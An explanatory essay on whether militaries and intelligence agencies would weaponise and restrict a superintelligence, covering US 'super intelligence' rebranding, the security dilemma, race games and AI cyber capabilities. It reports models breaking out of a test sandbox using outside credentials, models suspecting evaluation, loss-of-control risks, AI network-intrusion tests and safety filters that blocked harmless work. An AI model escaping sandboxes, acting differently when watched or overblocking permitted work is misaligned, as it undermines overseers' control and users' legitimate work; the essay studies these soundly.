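# Why national security actors would be expected to weaponise and restrict a general-purpose superintelligence

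## The prediction and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one is publicly known to have built one. Much writing on AI policy assumes that if someone did, armed forces and intelligence agencies would weaponise and restrict it. Weaponising a system here means using it, or what it produces, to gain a military, intelligence or coercive advantage over others. This includes non-violent uses, such as deciphering a rival's diplomatic cables. Restricting a system means limiting who may build, use, copy, export or learn about it. A government could do either without the other, which is one reason to separate the two claims before testing the prediction.

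### The terms

A superintelligence would be a single system that outperforms the best chemists, lawyers and campaign planners at their own work as reliably as a chess program beats grandmasters. A chess program is not a superintelligence because it can't do tasks outside chess, such as planning a holiday. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses "superintelligence" in this sense.

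Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. An AGI system matches people across most cognitive work, much as a capable new employee can handle invoices, contracts and an angry customer. The term is used loosely, though. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes AGI as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, which is already some way towards superintelligence. Many arguments about governments are framed in terms of AGI but apply at least as strongly to superintelligence. Arguments about superintelligence don't always apply to AGI, because those that depend on an overwhelming lead may fail for a system that is only as good as people.

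A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and it loses the label when more capable models overtake it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of each other that month. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in the preceding year, mostly thanks to AI, though human researchers still controlled the work.

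Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they are stored in files. Producing them is very expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. For a frontier model, that hardware is a large set of specialised chips. Customers of the November models never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet to servers that the developers or their cloud partners run, and TecAdmin notes that none of the models can be downloaded. A spy who wants to use one of these models can therefore either steal the weights or open an account, and protecting the weights from theft does not prevent access through an account.

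A general-purpose technology is one that spreads through most of an economy and improves as people find new uses for it. Electricity is the usual example. The same current can power a washing machine or a military radar station.

### What the US government means by "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published on the White House site as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, has an exuberant opening about technologies that exceed anything the founders of the field imagined, but its third section gives the new term the same meaning that an existing statute gives "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive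 Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives that meaning as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. This definition covers spam filters and programs that suggest what to watch next.

The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition. The old definition applies until the president or Congress replaces it.

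Trump's stated reason for the change was that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". He said this to the UN General Assembly a week before the order, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. It may not have worked, since Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) cites a poll in which 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% "super intelligence".

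The armed forces adopted the new vocabulary quickly. *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reports that a Navy memo requires it in operation orders, strategic assessments and wargame documentation, so a Navy wargame about "SI" may now involve only an ordinary chatbot. *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing Military.com, reports that under Marine Corps guidance the term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI.

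In November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* quotes its head, Cameron Stanley, describing the mission as harnessing "the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" for "decisive military superiority across every domain". This supports the prediction less than the wording suggests, because the department says the office's programmes will continue unchanged. Stanley's statement is good evidence that a defence official wants military advantage from AI, which few people doubted, but it is no evidence that the Pentagon has or expects a superintelligence. UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, drawing on Breaking Defense, notes that the term traditionally refers to a hypothetical system and that none exists.

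Spelling does not reliably identify the federal term, since both UA.News and MeriTalk print it as one word. When a US official says "super intelligence" after September 2026, it is safe to read the term as "AI".

### One set of weights, many users

Inspectors can identify missiles as weapons, count them, measure them and estimate their range. Dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, are harder to classify. General-purpose AI is an extreme case because the civilian and military versions can be the same file.

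In Anthropic's November release, whether the product is civilian depends on which filters are on and who holds the account. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everybody, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos goes to organisations that apply for access and pass the company's checks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable users ask for such things as working attack code, classifiers, which are programs that screen requests, block them and an older Claude model answers instead.

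Even knowing how a model is being used may not show whether the purpose is defensive or offensive. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find and repair flaws in the Firefox browser. A cyber command trying to break into someone else's computers would begin with the same search, and would differ from Mozilla only in what it did after finding a flaw. The developer also has difficulty judging which individual requests to block. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor and says that the safeguards are as robust as before, which implies that the earlier filters had stopped a lot of harmless work.

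An inspector who examined a model's weights could not tell whether its next user would be a hospital or a cyber command. A military could change the weights by training its own copy further on secret data, but researchers cannot yet reliably infer a model's purpose from its weights. Any rule that separates civilian from military use has to rely on accounts, filters, logs and contracts, all of which anyone with a stolen copy can ignore.

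Katzke and Futerman accept that the military and civilian applications of general-purpose AI are hard to tell apart, but they think a superintelligence project would be easier to identify. Intelligence agencies could watch its huge dedicated computing clusters, its power use and the movement of leading researchers to it. This is plausible for a separate state programme like the Manhattan Project, but less convincing if superintelligence comes from companies that already operate such clusters for paying customers. METR's findings at Anthropic, as The Indian Express reports them, support this doubt. The company's strongest models were unreleased internal ones, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, so a foreign agency that tracked only the growth of computing power could have missed it.

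### Who the national security actors are

National security actors are armed forces, intelligence agencies, and the political leaders and officials who direct them or control exports on security grounds. Their interests differ, for example over what to do about a newly found flaw in popular software, though writers often treat them as a single actor with one plan.

An intelligence agency may want to keep the flaw secret and use it. An army that runs the same software wants the flaw fixed. It also wants tools that thousands of ordinary soldiers can operate, which means giving thousands of people access. A commerce department wants to protect exporters, who lose sales when foreign buyers suspect their products. In the United States, that department also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which restricts exports of sensitive technology, so officials within one department can disagree.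 A head of government has to weigh all of this alongside jobs, electricity prices, allies and the next election.

Policy results from bargaining between different interests. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI that asked developers to give the government access to new models before publication. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access and the signed order for about a month. The change alone doesn't show who argued for what, but a security service writing the order by itself would be very unlikely to cut its own time by two thirds. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, has the same mixture of interests, since it includes both the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

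### The four claims

The prediction rests on four claims:

1. The system would confer large advantages on whoever held it.
2. Officials would recognise this.
3. They would seek to use it.
4. They would seek to deny it to others.

The claim about advantage could be wrong even if the system were highly intelligent. Wars also depend on fuel, shells and trained crews, which a better plan does not supply. Two rivals might acquire similar systems within weeks of each other, leaving neither ahead. The holder might also be unable to direct its system. Katzke and Futerman stress that a nuclear weapon needs human operators while a superintelligence would act autonomously, so a state could lose control of something more powerful than its own army.

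Recognition depends on information, most of which companies hold. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that policymakers struggle to judge the pace of progress because most research happens inside the laboratories. Official testing helps somewhat. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.2 before release. But Help Net Security also reports that both versions said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. According to Anthropic, this makes their behaviour outside a test harder to predict.

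Parts of the US government have already acknowledged in writing that advanced AI matters to national security. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". Two years earlier, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. The commission's advice is not binding, however, and some offices may take the issue seriously while others do not.

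A government might see the advantage of using a superintelligence and still hold back because its lawyers object or its commanders don't trust the system. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. An officer might accept the lower rate but would be reckless to accept the higher one. A government could also hold back because it fears how its rivals would react. A step that one state takes for its own safety can make its rivals less safe and lead them to respond in kind, which scholars call the security dilemma.

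Denial may not happen even if the rest of the prediction holds, because exports earn money, allies expect a share, and a government may believe in open markets. Trump told the United Nations that he would not "stifle growth" of the technology, and in the same speech called the contest with China a race that the United States must win. These positions are compatible if denial is aimed abroad. The June order includes a commitment to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, 2026). A state can guard a model's weights against foreign spies while letting any paying customer at home use the model. Export controls are therefore weak evidence that the same government would restrict its own companies or withhold information from its own public.

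The probability that every claim in the chain holds falls quickly with the number of claims. As an illustration, since nobody has measured these probabilities, if each of the four claims has a probability of 0.9 given that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. At 0.8 each, it is about 0.41. This is the probability that governments act as predicted and are also right about the advantage. The probability that they act as predicted is higher, because a government that wrongly believed a system was decisive would still buy it and restrict access to it.

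### Reasoning from weaker systems

Every observed case concerns either an AI system well short of superintelligence or an older technology such as the atomic bomb. A more capable system could strengthen the incentives to weaponise and restrict it. A ministry that treats today's models as office software and is content to let a rival buy them might behave differently towards a system it expected to decide a war. Its current restraint may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat a superintelligence.

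A more capable system could also change who is able to act. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence gave a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals, the small group controlling it would also be more powerful than every domestic institution, including the military and the intelligence agencies. That group might be a government agency, a company or a hybrid. The evidence from history and current policy mostly concerns states that could expect their laboratories to obey orders. If the laboratory were the stronger party, we could predict rather little about the outcome from what generals wanted.

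Secrecy makes both problems worse. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Anthropic is a private company that was acting for commercial and safety reasons, and it had invited the assessors in. A military programme would not invite outside assessors at all. If the prediction is right, much of the evidence for it would be hidden, so the lack of any public sign of a secret programme is only weak evidence against it. That lack can't count in favour of the prediction either, because then no observation could count against it. The more useful evidence is what governments find hard to hide: published orders, contracts, export rules, court filings, and complaints from the companies affected.

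## Theoretical arguments for treating superintelligence as a strategic asset

No government has had to decide what to do with a superintelligence, so the reasons for expecting governments to weaponise and restrict one come from theories about other decisions, such as how large a navy to build, which industries to protect and when to believe a rival's promises. Most of these theories suggest that a superintelligence would be a strategic asset, meaning something a state believes it cannot leave to the market because rivals could gain from it or cut off the state's access to it. They are less clear about what a state would then do, and some provide reasons to spread the technology.

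### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, started from the premise that no authority can hold states to their agreements. A state that feels unsafe must protect itself, and many of the ways it can do so make other states less safe. Within a country, a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding neighbours. By contrast, the navy Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open could also block German trade and cut off German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, the British government saw it as intended for use against Britain.

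In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. That depends partly on whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attack, and partly on whether a state gains by striking first. If defence has the advantage and outsiders can recognise defensive preparations, a state can make itself safe without frightening anyone. Even a peaceful state has to behave much as an aggressor would when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike.

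Superintelligence does badly on the second variable because the same weights can serve attackers and defenders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that current measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead.

Analysts disagree about whether a superintelligence would favour attack. Some worry that it could find the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear deterrence depends on. James Fearon, a political scientist, replies that states could defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can test this yet because no such system exists. But Jervis observes that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, and Rendall and colleagues think that even unjustified fears of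 a first strike might make states quick to shoot in a crisis. A defence ministry that can't rule out an attacker's advantage therefore has some reason to plan as though one exists.

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Around 1950, opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought it would almost certainly be catastrophic if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. A government deciding whether to wait on superintelligence would also have to judge how bad it would be to come second.

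### What makes an asset strategic

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, asked which goods and technologies deserve attention from the top of a government. Their answer is a product of three factors:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a gain or loss that falls on people other than those making the decision, so firms and individual military services don't take proper account of it. Nationalisation here means the degree to which the gain or loss falls on one nation and not on its rivals. It does not refer to public ownership.

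Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry units need machine guns, but most states can easily make or buy them, so cabinets don't need to give them special attention. The ITER fusion reactor is important and extremely hard to replicate, but its 35 partner nations will share what they learn. Aircraft engines score on all three factors. Chinese defence firms still lag behind the leading producers despite government support, because the research is expensive and much of the skill comes only with experience.

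A superintelligence would score high on importance almost by definition, but its externality score is less obvious. Governments often support a technology because private investors won't, but frontier AI has plenty of private funding. The policy writer Anton Leicht points out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that the American industry has advanced on venture capital and customer revenue without state direction. Security is a better argument for government involvement. If a company's model weights are stolen, it loses some revenue but its country may lose a military lead, and the company has no commercial reason to spend enough to prevent the larger loss. Ding and Dafoe also describe externalities that arise when early leads build on themselves, when benefits spread through a whole economy, as those of railways did, and when a few suppliers can cut a country off, as Britain's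 blockade did to Germany in the First World War by stopping the Chilean nitrates used in explosives. Ding and Dafoe found all three in AI and judged the spread of benefits to be the most important. For a system that could improve its own successors, the self-reinforcing lead might matter more.

The nationalisation score would depend partly on whether the state kept the weights secure, because it would lose its advantage if rivals could copy them. States would restrict a superintelligence because it was a national asset, but restriction would also help make it one.

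Ding and Dafoe's formula is advice to officials, who may not follow it. A review of six American reports on critical technologies from 1987 to 1991 found differing criteria and little serious research. Such exercises tended to rank technologies by importance alone, without considering whether they needed government help. Officials who worked that way would certainly list superintelligence, though perhaps for poor reasons.

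A technology can also be strategic without being kept scarce. Electricity and railways were strategic because a country gained by spreading them. Denying a technology to a rival can be expensive too. Ding and Dafoe warned that export controls on chip-making equipment could shift sales to European and Japanese competitors from American firms, which then held about half the world market. Their theory is a good reason to expect governments to take an interest in superintelligence, but a weaker reason to expect them to restrict it.

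### From a fast gain to a decisive advantage

The argument for locking it up comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the research, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of the research itself, each improvement increases the effort available for the next. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but it can stall if recalcitrance rises steeply because the easy improvements run out.

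A lead matters more the faster capability grows. Suppose one project is six months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Bostrom noted that the gap between rivals in past technological races, such as those for nuclear weapons and satellites, was usually between a few months and a few years. A follower that far behind would still be competing if the transition to superintelligence took decades, but if it took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started, and could then have a decisive strategic advantage.

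*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) specifies two conditions for superintelligence to give a state a decisive advantage. The gain must be very rapid or discontinuous, since rivals could match a gradual one. It must also undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still credibly threaten to destroy its enemy's cities has not lost decisively.

Bostrom thought that a state would probably nationalise a project on its territory if it believed the project was close to takeoff. A powerful state might also try to steal a foreign project, or destroy it if theft failed. He noted that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for such projects, presumably because few people thought superintelligence was near.

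A faster gain in capability would give a more decisive lead but leave officials less time to notice it and take control. Bostrom's argument therefore works best for a transition fast enough to leave rivals behind but expected far enough in advance for governments to prepare. The evidence so far points to something slower than his fast case, in which takeoff lasts weeks. METR found that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one, which suggests a doubling of the usual pace.

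### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this reasoning to make a dated forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He extrapolated growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and concluded that AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. Millions of copies working in parallel might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which would bring superintelligence before the end of the decade.

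He expected the military advantage to be decisive and "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". China could compete for it, in part by stealing weights and research secrets from American laboratories, whose security he thought very poor. A comfortable lead would let the United States spend some time making the system safe. If China drew level, the United States would lose that time as well as its military lead.

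Aschenbrenner concluded that no start-up could carry the responsibility for superintelligence, and that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined an arrangement more like the Pentagon's relationship with its large contractors than outright expropriation. In his account, the United States and its allies would then negotiate from strength, offering other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted rules on safety and proliferation.

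This argument combines a prediction with a recommendation, and readers can accept either without the other. The recommendation has the larger gaps. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government without unacceptable consequences. He also assumed that Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. These are reasons to doubt that the project is wise, but they don't show that a government would refuse to start it, since governments have often begun projects with less thought about how they would end.

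### A two-state game

A simple game shows how much a state's decision to race towards superintelligence depends on the size of the prize and the danger of trying for it. Each of two states chooses whether to race or restrain itself. The numbers below are illustrative rather than measured. Each is the payoff to the state making the choice, and higher is better.

| Version | Both restrain | Races alone | Restrains alone | Both race |
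|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large prize | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Small prize | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Large prize, with accidents | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

With the large prize, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each state whatever its rival does. It yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had restrained themselves.

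With the small prize, a state that trusts its rival does better by restraining itself, since 3 is more than 2. If the rival races with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*) + *p* = 2 − *p* for racing and 3(1 − *p*) for restraint, so racing is better only when *p* is above one half. Jervis describes this kind of situation using Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate all eat well, but each will run after a rabbit if he thinks the others are about to. "Trust dilemma" is a better name for it in international relations.

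The third version keeps the large prize and adds accidents that hurt both states, such as losing control of the system. Each state's expected loss from accidents is 1.5 if one state races and 3 if both do. Restraint is now better whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 4 − 1.5, or 2.5, compared with 3 for restraint. If the rival races, racing yields −2, compared with −1.5 for restraint.

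Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Their two states can differ in capability, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. As the perceived harm from catastrophe rises, the model can move through the same three situations, from a race to a problem of trust to mutual restraint. When the states are unequal, a fourth situation is possible, in which the leader pauses because it fears disaster while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build the system.

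In these games, a government has to restrict superintelligence whether it races or holds back. A government that has agreed not to build one has to stop its own companies from doing so and show its rival enough to be believed. A government that races has to keep its weights and methods from its rival. The theory therefore predicts restriction more firmly than weaponisation, provided that officials believe the prize or the danger is large.

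But officials may not consider every outcome in the table. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum ranked the outcomes if Britain, Russia or both built a line, and recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a large strategic advantage should also expect it to bring large risks. A system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would endanger its makers if they lost control of it, and their country's institutions if they kept control. Building it before every rival would also leave little time to develop ways to control it.

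Rivals also have a reason to attack a superintelligence project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons they might hold back. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no need to race them. The project might stay secret, but the size of the data centres makes that unlikely. Or the rivals might think they could win, which requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety. Espionage poses a similar dilemma, because rivals will keep up if they can steal the research and may turn to force if they can't.

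They argue that states face a trust dilemma, in which racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, whereas in the third version of the game restraint is always the better choice. Which version applies depends on how much danger the second racer adds. Suppose the shared loss is 1.5 when one state races and only 2 when both do. Racing alone still yields 2.5, less than mutual restraint, so two states that trust each other will hold back. But if the rival races, restraint yields −1.5 and racing yields −1, so a state has little reason to hold back if it expects most of the danger to arrive anyway.

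In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own system at 10% and the chance that China will build one if America doesn't at 20%, and regards the two outcomes as equally bad. A state concerned above all with its own survival will then build, even at some risk to humanity. Their case for restraint therefore rests on each side having good reason to think the other will hold back. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the way that fits their text, are 10 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice only if the rival is more than about 89% likely to race, which is why they think inspection could work without being perfect.

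Whether racing is the better choice depends on what officials believe about accidents. If the losses in the third version are halved, to 0.75 and 1.5, racing becomes the better choice in every case. Aschenbrenner and his critics largely agree about the prize but disagree about the danger of pursuing it, which is hard to estimate for a system that doesn't exist. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing open letters by scientists and polls of the public. These are weak evidence of what a general staff believes, since its work centres on the danger of losing to a rival.

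### Invention and use

All of this assumes that being first matters. Jeffrey Ding, who co-developed the formula for strategic assets, has since given reasons to doubt it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compared the industrial revolutions and found that leadership went to the countries that spread general-purpose technologies most widely through their economies. In the decades before the First World War, Germany excelled in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by training large numbers of mechanical engineers and using machine tools in many industries. Japan led in important areas of electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the American economy, which used computers more widely.

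Ding and Dafoe also describe a military case, in which Germany had an early lead over Britain in radar. The German navy did not share its work with the air force, and nobody properly connected the radar units to the fighters. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected a British bombing raid, but no fighters took off to meet it. Britain, with less advanced sets, had built radar into a working system of air defence. If superintelligence followed this pattern, a well-advised government would care more about training its officers and engineers than about reaching the frontier first, and heavy restrictions at home would work against that aim.

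The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the argument further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, and both from the slower process by which organisations change how they work. That last process limits how quickly AI takes effect, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect it to take decades. They also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and doubt that more intelligence automatically brings more power. On their view, one country may never suddenly gain a decisive advantage.

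Katzke and Futerman accept much of this if progress is gradual. If AI spreads as earlier general-purpose technologies did, they write, a state can stay competitive without being at the frontier, and the leader probably never gains a decisive lead. But they reply that the argument for racing assumes much more abrupt progress. A superintelligence might also weaken the constraint on which Ding's evidence depends. The countries in his cases were short of people who could adapt a new technology to a particular factory or regiment, and a system better than the best engineers could do much of that adapting itself. Some of the constraint would remain, because the system still couldn't pour concrete or make a cautious ministry sign a contract.

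Some military uses of AI require very little spread of the technology through the economy. An intelligence agency that wanted to read a rival's messages would need one secure building and a few hundred staff, and would gain nothing if the rest of the economy adopted the same tool. Narayanan and Kapoor do not cover military AI in their essay, partly because so much of it is secret, so the essay does not address the case most relevant here.

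Even if Ding is right about the sources of national power, officials may not act on his findings. Ding and Dafoe's historical account suggests that officials tend to notice what looks important in a weapon and miss what helps a whole economy.

### Predictions that help to cause what they predict

Securitisation is the political process by which an issue comes to be treated as a matter of national security, which justifies exceptional measures. Leicht, writing in early 2025, objected to treating it as inevitable for AI. His evidence was that American defence spending on AI was small, that the Chinese government controlled its AI laboratories much less tightly than its arms makers, and that President Trump had presented Stargate, a private data-centre plan of up to $500 billion, almost entirely in civilian terms. Computers and the internet had become enormously important without coming under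 military control.

Leicht thought that some groups had an interest in predicting securitisation. Leading AI developers could use close ties with government to keep out new competitors. Companies selling AI to the armed forces would benefit if investors expected a wave of contracts. Safety advocates had found that a Republican administration was more receptive to talk of security than of regulation. Once these groups had predicted securitisation, others adjusted their proposals and budgets to fit, which helped to bring it about.

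Talk of a race can also push states into one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. In the small-prize version of the game, a state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is 40% likely to race, but should race if it thinks the likelihood is 60%. Enough confident talk in Washington could raise China's estimate from 40% to 60% without any change in the technology.

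A prediction about what governments will do can be correct even if it influenced them or came from people with an interest in the claim. Leicht concedes that an external shock could remove the political and commercial obstacles, and that some level of capability would make government intervention nearly unavoidable. His doubts about military value applied to the models of early 2025 and their near successors, which are a poor guide to a superintelligence.

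Officials might sign a new defence contract or introduce a new secrecy rule because the technology offers a real advantage, or because they have been told for years that such an advantage was coming. Timing may help to separate these explanations. Controls that follow soon after a model demonstrates a dangerous ability are better evidence of a response to the technology than controls that follow a period of lobbying.

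## Analyses of the likely military and intelligence uses

A lead in superintelligence would decide a conflict only if the system let its holder do something that rivals could not counter. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation that works extensively on defence, tried in early 2025 to work out what that might be. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a Senate subcommittee their list of the problems AGI might cause:

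1. It could suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives a decisive advantage to whoever gets it first.
2. It could shift the global balance of power more broadly, in favour of the states that adopt it best.
3. It could help people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction.
4. It could become an actor in its own right, outside human control.
5. The race to build it could cause instability, and even a war, before anyone succeeded.

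Mitre's example of a wonder weapon was a system so good at breaking into computers that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to strike back by the same means. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave to defence analysts three months later, adds that no such tools exist. In the recorded version of his testimony, Mitre advised officials to experiment with AI and look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". This advice implies that no pathway was known, but it is still some evidence for the prediction, because a former Pentagon strategist was telling the government to look for decisive military uses before anyone had shown that any existed.

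*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned, contains differing views on how much AGI would change. In his essay, James Fearon thinks that neither a wonder weapon nor a large shift in the balance of power is likely enough to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attack. He expects more trouble from terrorists and propagandists. He also complains that if analysts may credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow, there are infinitely many threats and no sensible policy. He suggests asking what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

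The proposed uses can be assessed one at a time. Some military problems mostly require thinking, and a superintelligence might solve those soon after someone switched it on. Others also require factories, sensors or years of testing. But assessing each use separately can miss their combined effect. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a list of specific threats can give the false impression that a government could deal with them one at a time.

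### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Among military and intelligence uses, cyber operations come closest to requiring only intellectual work. The system can read code and test its ideas on a copy of the target software thousands of times a day. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers.

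The UK AI Security Institute has measured part of this ability with a simulated company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which would take a human expert well over a working day. In results the institute published in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never finished and completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the last two, since three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Both companies have since released stronger models.

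A model's success rate on a long chain of steps can rise quickly. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model that finished the whole chain 30% of the time would succeed at about 96% of individual steps. Raising that to 99% would let it finish 72% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the arithmetic helps explain how one generation of models can fail every time and the next can sometimes succeed.

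Nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders or shutting down accounts, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The results therefore apply more to poorly defended companies than to a general staff's command network. The most sensitive military systems are also air-gapped, meaning they are not connected to outside networks. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even AGI would have no reliable way around this isolation. He adds that Russia has had every incentive to use its full range of cyber weapons against Ukraine but has not come close to disabling Ukrainian society. This is good evidence about human hackers, but weaker evidence about a system that could attack thousands of targets at once.

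Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that greater investment by both sides can favour attack at first and defence later. When both armies in a ground war are small, the defender leaves gaps in a long border that the attacker can slip through, but as both armies grow, the defender can eventually cover the whole border. In software, both sides look for the same flaws, and the attacker can exploit any it finds before the defender has found and repaired them.

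A simplified version shows the pattern. Suppose a program has *N* flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. The expected number that the attacker knows about and the defender has missed is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If there are 100 flaws and each side has a probability *p* of finding any one of them, the attacker can use about 9 when *p* is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, 9 when it is 0.9, and 1 when it is 0.99. Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender.

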